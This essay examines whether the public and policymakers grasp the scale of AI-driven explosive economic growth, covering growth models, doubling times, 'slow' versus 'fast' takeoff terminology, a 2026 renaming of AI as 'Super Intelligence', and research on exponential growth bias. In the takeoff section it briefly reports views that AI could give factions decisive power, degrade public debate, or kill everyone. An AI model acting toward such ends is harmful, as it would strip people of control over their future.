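# Do the public and policymakers grasp how large an AI-driven growth explosion would be?

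## What a growth explosion is and what it would mean to grasp one

A growth explosion, which economists also call explosive growth, is a hypothetical period in which the economy grows by roughly 30% a year or more, about ten times the normal rate in today's rich countries. The world economy has never grown that fast. Most discussion of the idea concerns artificial intelligence (AI). If machines could do most human work, including the research that leads to better machines, output might no longer depend on the slow growth of the human workforce.

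The idea is older than today's AI. In 1966 the mathematician Irving John Good wrote of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines. In 2001 the economist Robin Hanson used a simple model to explore how machines able to do most jobs might affect growth. The growth rate in the model jumped from 4.3% a year to on the order of 40%, the pace at which computing capacity was then improving.

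In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) call growth explosive when real gross world product in a year exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, a definition that most of the later debate can share. Gross world product is the market value of everything the world produces in a year, and "real" means adjusted for inflation. Comparing output with its earlier peak excludes recoveries. If a disaster cut output from 100 to 60 and it climbed back to 90 the next year, it would have grown by 50% but still be well below 130. A single year above the threshold meets the definition. In *The Great Inflection?*, Clancy, an economist, and Besiroglu, an AI researcher, debated slower but longer growth, at ten times the past century's rate, or about 20% a year, for at least a decade.

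Growth today is far below either threshold. The International Monetary Fund expected advanced economies to grow by 2.1% in 2026, the United States by 2.3% and the world by 3.1%, according to Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026). These rates are not unusually low. US output per person has grown by about 1.9% a year since 1870, a period that includes two world wars, the Great Depression and the arrival of electricity and computers, according to Wynne and Derr's *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*. Growth of 30% would be about ten times the world's present rate and thirteen or fourteen times that of the rich countries, so "tenfold" is approximate. Several East Asian economies have grown at double-digit rates, but they were catching up with richer countries.

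### Doubling times

The distance between 2.5% and 30% is easier to see in doubling times. A doubling time is the number of years that a quantity growing at a steady rate takes to double. If output grows by a fraction g each year, then after T years it has multiplied by (1 + g) to the power T. Setting that equal to 2 and solving for T gives

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For growth of 2.5%, g is 0.025, and T is 0.693 divided by 0.0247, or about 28 years. For 30% it is 0.693 divided by 0.262, or about 2.6 years.

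| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after 10 years | Size after 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 28 years | 1.3 times | 1.9 times |
| 4.5% | 16 years | 1.6 times | 3 times |
| 15% | 5 years | 4 times | 33 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 14 times | 700 times |

The values in the last column differ so much because each doubling starts from the result of the one before. In twenty-five years, an economy doubles less than once at 2.5% growth and about nine and a half times at 30%. Adding 30% of the starting amount each year for twenty-five years would make the economy 8.5 times as large, instead of 700 times.

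For a rich country, even the 4.5% row describes a boom. The United States has not had a ten-year stretch of growth above 3.5% since 1992–2001, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The institute also calculated that if US growth averaged 3.5% instead of 2.5%, the economy would reach $54.7 trillion in 2050 instead of $43.7 trillion, a difference of about a quarter. An economy growing 30% a year would expand by a quarter in about ten months.

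The 700-fold figure shows what the rate would amount to over a generation. It is not a prediction, and Erdil and Besiroglu's definition does not require the growth to last that long. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, made the same contrast without choosing an end date: the world economy has doubled every 20 to 30 years since 1900, and at 30% growth it would double every two or three years.

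### How AI could make growth feed on itself

Output comes from labour and capital (machines, buildings and other equipment). A society can invest part of this year's output in more capital, but that won't give it more adult workers next year. A workshop that keeps buying lathes for the same staff soon gains very little from each new one. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, attribute the steadiness of modern growth to this limit on labour. Because labour is scarce, growth has depended on technology that makes each worker more productive, and in the developed world that technology has improved by about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution.

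Now suppose that a machine can do whatever a worker does. In the simplest version of Trammell and Korinek's model, output is then

Y = AK + BL

where K is the stock of machines, L is the number of human workers, and A and B are their productivities. A has a concrete meaning here: it is the number of new machines that one machine can build in a year. The shortage of labour no longer holds anything back, because investment can buy more of what does the work. If one machine can build one more in a year, and people put 35% of output into new machines while 5% of the old ones wear out, the stock grows by 30% a year, and output soon grows at nearly the same rate. This happens with no improvement in technology at all. If A rises too, growth keeps accelerating.

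Erdil and Besiroglu roughly calculated what an AI system that does a person's work would cost. They took an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, priced that much computing at the hardware costs of the time, and arrived at about $15,000 per digital worker. At that price, growth in their model passes 30% a year once the economy invests about a fifth of its output, which Western countries have often done. The result depends heavily on the brain estimate. If the brain performs ten times as many operations a second, explosive growth looks unlikely at those prices, though the price of computing has been halving about every two and a half years.

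Research adds a second loop. Any number of people can use the same idea at once, which is not true of a lathe. Doubling all the workers and machines should therefore do more than double output, because the additional researchers also find ideas that make everyone else more productive. Economists call this increasing returns to scale. Larger output pays for more AI workers, some of whom do research, and the growth rate itself climbs. Against this, ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Erdil and Besiroglu write the balance between the two forces as a condition for accelerating growth:

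λ/φ + β > 1

β is the percentage by which output rises when the stock of machines, including AI, rises by 1% and technology stays the same. The ratio λ/φ is the percentage by which technology eventually improves when research effort rises by 1%. One estimate of this ratio from US data is about 0.32, so the condition requires β to be above 0.68. Under the usual assumption that doubling all inputs doubles output, β is 1 once machines can replace workers, so the condition is easily met.

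Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend the argument to an economy in which several fields of research help one another and higher output funds them all. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, their shorter account for general readers, reports that growth becomes explosive once AI does just 13% of the tasks in every sector, including research. This assumes that the tasks left to people never hold up the rest. Where they do, growth explodes only if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough, and explosive growth might take many decades to appear in an economy just past the threshold. Trammell and Korinek put more weight on production than on research. Machines that can build machines would raise growth dramatically in nearly all the models they review, whereas automating research alone might not.

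Even a one-off gain could count as explosive if it came quickly. In one of Erdil and Besiroglu's examples, machines take over nine tenths of all tasks, people move to the remaining tenth, and output rises a hundredfold. If that rise were spread evenly over about seventeen years or less, growth would exceed 30% a year. They trust this argument less than the other two, partly because it depends on a practically unlimited supply of machine effort.

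Economists disagree about whether any of this will happen. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even. The Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.1 percentage points to annual growth over the next few years, according to Harford (2025), *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*

### Four meanings of "grasping"

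With experts this far apart, it would be a mistake to treat everyone who doubts a growth explosion as someone who has failed to grasp it. The word covers at least four things:

- *Awareness* is having heard that AI might make growth explode.
- *Comprehension* is understanding how large the change would be if it happened.
- *Judgement* is having weighed the evidence and given the event a considered probability.
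- *Action* is doing what that probability calls for, whether in a household's plans or a government's budget.

A person or an institution can have one of these without the next. In the White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter of the annual Economic Report of the President, government economists write that AI able to perform all human tasks would lead to "absolutely explosive growth", but they leave that case out of their analysis and turn to narrower kinds of AI. They were plainly aware of the possibility, but the passage doesn't show whether they had worked out how large the growth would be, or how likely they thought it was.

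Only comprehension is strictly a matter of understanding, because only its questions have answers that anyone can check. For example, an economy that grows by 30% a year for 25 years ends up about 700 times larger, whether or not AI ever causes such growth. Awareness depends mostly on what someone happens to have read. Judgement depends on open questions about technology, regulation and bottlenecks, on which equally informed people disagree. Action depends on all three, and also on what people value, what preparation costs and whether they have the power to do anything.

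Fully understanding a growth explosion takes both the arithmetic and some sense of what would have to change in the world for output to rise so much. Someone might correctly answer "fourteen times larger in ten years" and picture only bigger salaries. Writers on the subject therefore use historical comparisons, such as the "century in a decade" in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025). People's sense of these changes is harder to test than their arithmetic, since nobody knows in detail what such an economy would look like.

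A well-informed sceptic can meet both criteria. In a debate with Besiroglu, the economist Matt Clancy calculated that ten years of growth at 20% would squeeze about 90 years of progress at the usual 2% into a decade, and observed that 90 years had been enough to go from covered wagons to rocket ships. Clancy nevertheless gave explosive growth only a 10% to 20% chance, even if AI came to do the vast majority of human tasks, while Besiroglu gave it 65%. They disagreed about how likely the change was, though they had the same size of change in mind. Wynne and Derr, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, are a less clear case. They drew a line for an AI "singularity" on a chart of US living standards, then wrote that little evidence supports giving it much weight. Because the line is hypothetical and their text gives no growth rate for it, it is weaker evidence of their understanding than Clancy's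 calculation is of his.

Someone who is certain that AI will set off a growth explosion could fail the same test by expecting it to make the economy about twice as large by 2050. Ordinary growth of 2.5% a year would nearly do that anyway.

This is also why a growth forecast alone reveals so little about understanding. Suppose an economist gives a 10% chance to growth of 30% a year and a 90% chance to growth of 2.5%. Asked for the most likely outcome, this economist will say 2.5%, and so would a colleague who had never heard of explosive growth. (The probability-weighted average is 5.25%, but surveys often ask for a single best guess or report the middle answer.) To separate size from likelihood, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked for both unconditional and conditional forecasts in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the working paper behind the Forecasting Research Institute's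 summary. An unconditional forecast is a best guess that takes every possibility into account. A conditional forecast says what would happen if a stated scenario came true, and respondents also gave the probability of each scenario. Even the conditional forecasts involved some judgement, because the scenarios described what AI could do and left respondents to decide what that would mean for growth.

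*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) goes further and assigns no probabilities at all. It runs three sets of assumptions about AI through one economic model, and in the most extreme scenario US growth reaches 15% a year by 2030. Readers can follow that calculation, and see that the economy would double about every five years if growth stayed at that rate, without believing the assumptions.

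People can also call for action on AI without expecting a growth explosion. In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, signed a statement calling for urgent preparation for AI's economic effects. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), which announced the statement, the economist Anton Korinek argued that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". Acemoglu signed as well. A person who expects AI to add a tenth of a percentage point to growth in the next few years can still want governments to prepare, because they are concerned for workers or because the forecast might be wrong.

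## How the words and measures used for AI growth mislead

People who write about AI and growth use some ordinary words in special senses, which can easily mislead newcomers. The best-known example is "slow takeoff." Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, or in which its effects on the world accelerate. Someone who hears that an expert expects a slow takeoff will probably picture decades of gradual change.

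### Slow and fast takeoff

According to the research group AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days. *Takeoff speeds* (2018), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, later argued that takeoff would be slow, but defined the word by the growth of the world economy. By this definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles, and fast otherwise.

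Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that world output grew fastest between 1950 and 1973, at nearly 5% a year, which doubles it in about 15 years. Even the "slow" case would therefore be faster than any sustained growth of the world economy on record, and the definition then has output doubling in a single year. On Bostrom's scale, a takeoff that lasted a few years would be moderate.

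The word can also give the wrong idea of which case involves more change. Suppose that two economies start at a size of 100 and that each first doubles within a single year in year six:

| Year | "Slow" path: growth | "Slow" path: size | "Fast" path: growth | "Fast" path: size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 105 | 3% | 103 |
| 2 | 10% | 116 | 3% | 106 |
| 3 | 20% | 139 | 3% | 109 |
| 4 | 30% | 180 | 3% | 113 |
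| 5 | 50% | 270 | 3% | 116 |
| 6 | 100% | 541 | 100% | 232 |

The left-hand path is slow by Christiano's definition, because output more than doubles between the start of year two and the end of year five. Yet its economy is larger than the other path's in every year, and more than twice as large at the end. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes the same point about AI progress. If you draw both cases on one graph, the "slow" line is higher throughout. This is one reason to avoid the terms, as Davidson does.

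Christiano wrote that a slow takeoff seems to mean a larger impact, sooner. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects a fast takeoff, called that wording disingenuous in a discussion published as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). "Sooner" means sooner relative to the arrival of superintelligent AI, and people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect that arrival to be later, so a slow takeoff won't necessarily bring large changes at an earlier date. The table leaves out this difference in timing, because it puts both one-year doublings in year six. If the "fast" economy doubled in year three instead, it would be well ahead by the end of that year.

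Raemon (2024), in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, admitted to having long misread "slow takeoff" as a statement about calendar time, and predicted that policymakers would do the same and conclude that they had longer to prepare. Raemon proposed "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", and rejected "continuous" and "discontinuous" only because people won't stick to words with so many syllables. One reader replied that "fast" had always seemed a natural description of how steep the curve is, and suggested separate words for the start (soon or late) and the pace (gradual or rapid). These accounts come from a few people who follow the subject closely and don't test what officials understand, but a minister who hears the term once in a briefing is unlikely to interpret it better than a close follower who misread it for years.

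Even a reader who knows the definition may not be able to tell whether a given future counts as a slow or a fast takeoff. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes a future in which AI starts as a small part of the economy but grows much faster than the rest. The technology could progress gradually for years while AI remained too small to affect total output, and then output would shoot up. A reply to the post works out the timing, assuming AI can fully replace human work. If AI's output triples every year, total output first doubles in a single year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. In the four years before that, AI grew from almost nothing to half of the total, which together with ordinary growth more than doubled the economy, so the takeoff counts as slow under the definition.

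Suppose AI's output grows tenfold every year. The first one-year doubling of total output starts when AI produces only an eighth as much as people do. Over the previous four years, AI has added only 12.5% to output. The takeoff is fast even though the technology has improved at a steady rate. There is some historical support for the gradual pattern. AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long, and found only two, both before 3000 BC, a period for which output estimates are very rough.

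### What output leaves out

Christiano's definition depends on output, and so do several others. Ajeya Cotra, another AI researcher, has defined "transformative AI" as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster if people used it wherever it was profitable. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, argues in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that output is a poor guide to the events that matter most. (GDP, or gross domestic product, measures a single country's output.) He considers the crucial date to be the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, and thinks it could easily come years before growth picks up.

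Kokotajlo argues that advances in AI would cause both events, but they need not be the same advances, and the delays may differ. The whole economy would speed up only after firms design products, build factories and displace established competitors, and after AI becomes cheaper than the workers it replaces. Political power might require much less. A system that costs a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive for office work but could be worth the money to a political faction. Kokotajlo also imagines rival powers that keep their best AI instead of selling it, and persuasive AI that damages public debate so badly that societies can no longer deal with the problem.

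Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but the growth of world output did not speed up much until around 1850. Christiano replied that growth in Europe was already unusual by then. The United Kingdom's population had grown by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, which was fast for the time, and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. Kokotajlo accepted that the example was weaker support than it had seemed. His main argument does not depend on it, because he claims only that the two dates could be far apart, in either order.

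Yudkowsky goes further and expects growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone. Someone who forecasts an ordinary economy for the next decade therefore doesn't necessarily expect AI to achieve little. They may think it will end the world before the statistics change.

Economists have a different complaint, that GDP measures production for the market and not how well off people are. If a free AI tutor replaces an equally good paid one, the pupil loses nothing and the family saves money, but the lost fees count as a fall in output. Price indexes can mislead too. Imagine a household that spends $50 a week on things AI can make and $50 on things it can't, such as land. If AI makes the first group ten times cheaper, the same shopping costs $55, and the household's income buys about 1.8 times as much as before. If AI makes them ten thousand times cheaper, the shopping costs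 just over $50, and the income still buys only about twice as much. Measured this way, the far larger advance in technology hardly shows. Growth statistics can also overstate how well off people are. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, also on Astral Codex Ten, points out that they could still work after AI had wiped out humanity, if someone found a way to price what the machines made for themselves.

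GDP still has advantages as a measure. Governments already publish it, and most people have some idea of what a boom or a recession feels like. Two people who disagree about AI can write down a growth rate and a date and later find out who was right. Forecasters have done this on the prediction site Metaculus, which has a question using Christiano's definition. Kokotajlo would judge takeoff by five conditions, including whether small failures give warning of large ones, how many projects are close to the lead and how alarmed people are. He concedes that these lack precise criteria. Christiano also expects growth to track the other things that matter, so that AI powerful enough to bring great military advantages would bring very fast growth too.

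A growth explosion would be a surge in output, so output is the right measure of its size, but it is a poor early warning. Kokotajlo had heard people argue that transformative AI must be more than five years away because otherwise the economy would already show its effects. However, these effects appear only after people have put the technology to use, so normal growth figures today can't rule out a sudden change soon.

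### Three questions in one

That mistake comes from treating three questions as one: how capable AI becomes, how quickly people adopt it, and what it then does to the economy. Two of Yudkowsky's examples show the difference. People can already design a vaccine in about a day, and most of the remaining time goes to bureaucracy. An AI that designed one in an hour would be far more capable, but patients would get the vaccine almost no sooner. Likewise, an AI able to build self-driving cars can't by itself get permission to put them on the road.

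Widespread adoption of AI doesn't necessarily mean a large rise in output. Nearly every office might use AI to write its reports, yet output might barely change if the work still had to wait for the same number of people to read and approve them.

Public statements often answer one of the three questions but sound as if they answer all three. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently warned of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field", as quoted by Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. There is no agreed unit of smartness and no way to convert the number into a rate of growth, though it sounds like a measurement. Cotra's definition of transformative AI has a subtler version of the problem. It defines a level of AI ability by the economic effect the AI would have if it were adopted wherever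 it was profitable. A listener who overlooks this condition will take the arrival of transformative AI to mean that the economy has already sped up.

More careful writers separate at least some of these questions. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to map disagreements about AI risk, treats separately whether there will be an intelligence explosion, whether capability will jump suddenly, and how fast the economy will then grow. In its account, the economist Robin Hanson expects neither an intelligence explosion nor a jump, but still expects the economy to double every few weeks or months. In a growth explosion at 30% a year, doubling would take 2.6 years. Rejecting an intelligence explosion is therefore no reason to expect ordinary growth. The project merges two of the questions at one point by assuming that an intelligence explosion would bring a similar explosion in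 the economy, which Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky would both dispute.

### When all AI became "Super Intelligence"

Until recently, "superintelligence" was one of the less ambiguous words in this debate. Definitions varied, but it usually meant a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Then, on 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, an executive order that instructs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI".

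The order uses the existing legal definition of AI for the new name, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals set by people. The name is therefore not reserved for more powerful systems, and software that recommends films would qualify. In her legal analysis *AI by any other name?*, Jennifer Dickey describes the immediate change as linguistic and warns that organisations will have to manage two vocabularies for what may be the same systems. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition of the new term.

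On 23 September, six days before the order, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on artificial superintelligence. The word still had its old meaning, so Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) could describe them as drawing a line at "one type of AI". Someone who had learned the word from a federal website would think they wanted to ban all AI.

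The White House said it changed the name because today's systems far exceed what people imagined when the term "artificial intelligence" was first used. That reason is about capability, but officials also applied the new name to older policies. According to *The government stops saying AI* (2026), from the monitoring site Inside the Suits, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the order mentions the previous administration's "SI policies". *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) treats the new name as an attempt to improve the technology's image, which would explain why it doesn't distinguish between kinds of AI.

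The new name spread quickly but unevenly. Inside the Suits counted 45 uses of "AI" and none of "Super Intelligence" on the government's AI.gov site on 2 October. By the end of the month the site had become "SI.gov" and had dropped "AI". In early December Giella still found both terms side by side on State and Energy department pages. Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu, also of California, said that Congress would use "SI" only for a model that had reached superintelligence or come close to it.

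These examples show that official language is inconsistent, but they aren't evidence of how ordinary readers have understood it. Still, the inconsistency could mislead people about growth forecasts. Acemoglu's very low estimate is about the next few years, whereas Trammell and Korinek's models of very rapid growth assume machines that can fully replace workers. In the government's new vocabulary, both are forecasts about the effects of Super Intelligence. A reader who saw them together could easily think that economists disagreed wildly about one question, when much of the gap comes from their assumptions about what the machines can do.

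## How people misjudge compound growth

When a forecaster writes that the economy will grow by 30% a year, readers have to work out where that rate leads, and most people who try guess far too low. This error is called exponential growth bias, the tendency to judge compound growth as if it were closer to linear than it is. Psychologists and economists have studied it for about fifty years, mostly with savings, loans and invented statistics, and at least once with the growth of a whole economy.

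### The first experiments

In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria published what seems to be the first experiment on the subject. They showed people an exponentially growing quantity, as a row of numbers or a graph, and asked them to continue it by intuition. Timmers and Wagenaar's *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* gives an example of such a series, an index that stands at 3 in 1971 and at 7, 20, 55 and 148 in the next four years. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the index should reach 22,026 in 1980.

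Most people in the 1975 experiment answered as if the growth exponent were about a fifth of its true size when they saw numbers, and about a twenty-fifth when they saw a graph. In the example, using a fifth of the true exponent would give a guess of about 400 for 1980, and using a twenty-fifth would give about 180, hardly more than the last number shown.

People did much better when the numbers fell. In reverse, the same index would drop from 22,026 to 403 in the first five years and reach 3 in 1980. Timmers and Wagenaar gave such falling series to 35 students in Utrecht, who had half a minute per series and were told not to use formal mathematics. Among those asked to predict the value for 1980, the median participant now took account of more than half of the exponent, and the best quarter were about right. Timmers and Wagenaar attribute the improvement to the fact that most of the fall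 happens within the numbers shown, and that the series can't go below zero. With a rising series, the right answer is far larger than any number shown, and few people guess that high.

Researchers disagreed about why people underestimate exponential growth. The psychologist Jones argued that people fit a simpler curve to what they see. In *Do not inflate exponentially the evidence for the polynomial model*, Keren (1984) preferred a model in which people recognise exponential growth but misjudge its parameters, though he granted that the underestimation was much better documented than its cause.

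Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, called one of the field's seminal early studies "seriously flawed" and complained that researchers increasingly cite it. But the evidence that people underestimate exponential growth doesn't depend on any single early study. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, asked 521 people to continue trends in scatterplots. They continued straight lines accurately but underestimated exponential trends when the data were noisy. More data may not help much, as Wagenaar and Timmers reported in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*. The 122 participants in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* still greatly underestimated it during the Covid-19 epidemic, when it was in the news every day.

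### Two formulas for the error

If a quantity starts at size k and grows at a rate r, its true size after t years is

k(1 + r)^t

Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, restate Wagenaar and Sagaria's model in this notation. The size that a person perceives is

a · k(1 + r)^(bt)

where b is between 0 and 1, and a is 1 or slightly more. The number b shrinks the exponent, and a partly makes up for this by raising the whole estimate. Schonger and Sele call this an "as-if" model, because it predicts people's answers without claiming to describe how they think.

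When a is 1, b is the share of the years that the person in effect counts. If b is 0.5, the person perceives only five years of growth over a ten-year period. At 2.5% a year, the economy becomes 1.28 times as large, but the person perceives 1.13 times, which is 12% too low. At 30% a year, the true multiple is 13.8 and the perceived one is 3.7, which is 73% too low, even though the person has the same b in both cases. The true size divided by the perceived size is (1 + r)^((1 − b)t), which rises with the growth rate and the number of years. The error is therefore largest when growth is fast and lasts a long time, which is the case that matters here.

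A value of 0.5 is also generous. Wagenaar and Sagaria found a value of 0.2 for rows of numbers. At that value, the person would count only two of the ten years and think that 30% annual growth made the economy 1.7 times as large.

One weakness of this model is that it produces an error even after one year, before anything has compounded. Someone with a b of 0.5 would hear that an economy had grown by 30% and perceive a rise of 14%. In *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption* (2016), Levy and Tasoff found that three quarters of their respondents got such one-period questions exactly right. They proposed a mixture of compound and straight-line growth instead. For a starting size of 1 and a steady rate, the perceived size is

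(1 + αr)^t + (1 − α)rt

Here α measures accuracy. When α = 1, the second term vanishes and the person's estimate is correct. When α = 0, only 1 + rt remains, which is a straight line because the person adds the same amount every year. Values in between work as if some of the interest on a savings account were set aside each year and earned nothing more.

| | 2.5% for 10 years | 30% for 10 years | 30% for 25 years |
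|---|---|---|---|
| True multiple | 1.28 | 13.8 | 706 |
| Wagenaar and Sagaria's model, b = 0.5 | 1.13 | 3.7 | 27 |
| Levy and Tasoff's model, α = 0.6 | 1.26 | 6.4 | 66 |
| Levy and Tasoff's model, α = 0 | 1.25 | 4.0 | 8.5 |

In Levy and Tasoff's model, the bias is almost harmless at ordinary growth rates. After a decade of 2.5% growth, someone who ignores compounding entirely will underestimate the economy's size by about 2%, so they are unlikely to notice the mistake during a lifetime in a normal economy. But the same bias would make them greatly underestimate a growth explosion. After 25 years, an economy that grew by 30% a year would be about 380 times as large as one that started at the same size and grew by 2.5% a year. Someone who ignores compounding would expect it to be about five times as large.

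Levy and Tasoff estimated α for a representative sample of Americans. Respondents compared the values of two financial assets in ten questions and earned more for accurate answers. They took part online, so they could use a calculator or ask a friend. Even so, about a third were fully biased, with an α of 0. The median was 0.6, and 96% had an α below 1. Accuracy was unrelated to age or education. Among people with similar incomes and education, full accuracy was associated with 55% to 90% more accumulated assets than full bias, though this doesn't prove that the bias caused the difference.

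People's estimates also depend on the period over which a growth rate is stated. Growth of 30% a year is the same as about 2.2% a month. A fully biased person, who ignores compounding, would expect the economy to be 4 times as large after ten years if given the yearly rate, but about 3.7 times as large if given the monthly rate. The monthly estimate is lower because shorter periods leave more compounding to overlook.

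### Estimates of economic growth

Christandl and Fetchenhauer (2009), in *How laypeople and experts misperceive the effect of economic growth*, ran four experiments to test whether people make the same mistake about a national economy as they do about assets and invented indexes. One question was how much national income would rise over 25 years if the economy grew by 5% a year. Mother Jones (2009) reported the same rate and period, which give the researchers' answer of a 238.64% rise (1.05^25 = 3.3864).

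About nine in ten participants guessed too low, according to a passage from the study that the economist Bryan Caplan quoted on Econlib (2009). Only 10% to 15% gave an answer between half and twice the true value.

Judging by these figures, most people did worse than if they had ignored compounding. Anyone who multiplied 5% by 25 would have answered 125%, just inside the range, which starts at 119%. At least 85% of participants were outside the range, and no more than about 11% guessed too high, so roughly three quarters or more must have answered below 119%, which is less than linear growth would give. Wagenaar and Sagaria's formula can produce such answers (with a b of 0.5, it gives a rise of 84%), but Levy and Tasoff's can't, because its lowest estimate is linear growth. Christandl and Fetchenhauer attribute the low estimates to several unsuitable methods of solving the problem. Similarly,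 when Levy and Tasoff asked about accounts with regular deposits, a third of the answers were smaller than the total deposits, so some people were also failing at addition.

Experts did better than laypeople, but they also clearly underestimated growth at rates above 1% a year. Paying participants for accuracy made no difference, which suggests that carelessness wasn't the main problem. People who enjoy demanding mental work gave better estimates, as did men.

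People who know a shortcut can estimate compound growth fairly accurately. In Marginal Revolution's *Estimating Economic Growth* (2009), the economist Alex Tabarrok recommended the rule of 70, which divides 70 by the growth rate in per cent to get the approximate doubling time. At 5% the economy doubles in 14 years and would quadruple in 28, so after 25 years it should have somewhat more than tripled. The writer at Mother Jones, who hadn't known the rule, guessed a doubling time of about 12 years and therefore a rise of 300%, which was too high, though people more often guess too low. The rule becomes less accurate at explosive rates. At 30% it gives a doubling time of 2.3 years instead of 2.6, and over a decade that difference would turn a 14-fold increase into an estimate of nearly 20-fold.

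Caplan had long argued that people without economic training are too pessimistic about the economy, and he thought the results fit this view. But he also asked whether people would have made the same mistake about the growth of algae, which would mean the study mainly showed poor numeracy. Most of the evidence supports this second reading. People also underestimate the growth of epidemics, savings and meaningless indexes, and Christandl and Fetchenhauer's participants did only slightly better when the question was about a financial investment. They did do slightly better, though, so the subject itself may have some effect. One of Caplan's readers suggested that a tripling of national income sounds too far-fetched to give as an answer, whereas three times as much algae is easy to imagine.

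### Whether people know that they err

These errors would matter less if people distrusted their guesses and looked up the answer. In the legend about the invention of chess, the king agrees to pay the inventor one grain of corn for the first square of the board, two for the second, and so on, doubling up to the 64th. He later learns that all the corn in the world would not be enough. Levy and Tasoff (2017), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Overconfidence*, point out that the king misjudged both the amount of corn and his own ability to estimate it.

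They tested for the second mistake with 96 students at the Claremont Colleges in California. The students answered 32 questions about growing assets without a calculator and could earn up to $25, depending on the accuracy of one answer chosen at random. They also stated how much they would pay to see the correct answer. Students who worked without help earned $11.33 on average, so seeing the correct answer was worth about $13.67 to them, but the average offer was only $5.70. By this measure, 86% of the students were overconfident, and the least accurate tended to be the most overconfident.

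The students offered an average of $4.59 to use a spreadsheet, but having one did not significantly improve their answers.

In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019) looked more closely at this second result. They gave business students 14 questions about household finance, first without a calculator and then with one. After each answer, the students estimated the chance that it was within 10% of the correct value, and in the first round they also said what they would pay for a calculator. Comparing the two rounds separates arithmetic errors, which a calculator removes, from conceptual errors, such as not knowing which calculation to do. The simplest questions asked what an investment would be worth after some years. The hardest involved a savings plan with yearly payments, each of which grows for a different length of time.

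The students greatly overestimated their accuracy. On average, they were also willing to pay too much for the calculator, and their offers were barely related to how much it helped. They wanted it most for questions that felt difficult, often because they didn't know what to type in. So people can underestimate their own errors and also expect too much of a tool.

Anyone who knows the formula can work out the effect of 30% annual growth on a phone in a few seconds, and an official with a team of economists has even less reason to get it wrong. But people usually check a figure because it seems doubtful, and an intuitive guess that the economy would be four times as large after ten years may not seem doubtful.

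### Known rates and predicted rates

Exponential growth bias leads people to misjudge where a known growth rate leads. It does not explain why someone predicts a low rate. Clancy, for example, did the arithmetic correctly and still thought explosive growth unlikely. Christandl and Fetchenhauer told participants to suppose growth of 5%, whether or not they believed it. Belief is a separate matter, which Meikle and Bonner have studied in experiments about AI.

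The experiments with rows of numbers are a partial exception, because people had to infer the rate from the data. Someone looking at a chart of AI progress could make the same mistake, underestimate what the systems will be able to do in five years, and so expect too little growth. But output in rich countries has risen slowly and steadily, so anyone who extends that trend correctly will predict ordinary growth. It can also be reasonable to expect a steep curve to flatten, since most exponential processes eventually run into limits, as Schonger and Sele note. Timmers and Wagenaar told students to assume that nothing would stop the trend, but people forecasting the economy are given no such assurance.

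The bias can even make people state a growth rate that is too high. Suppose someone thinks AI will make the economy four times as large in ten years, which implies growth of about 15% a year. If they divide the total rise of 300% evenly among the ten years, they will answer 30%, and a survey will record a prediction of explosive growth from someone who expects an economy growing at about half that rate.

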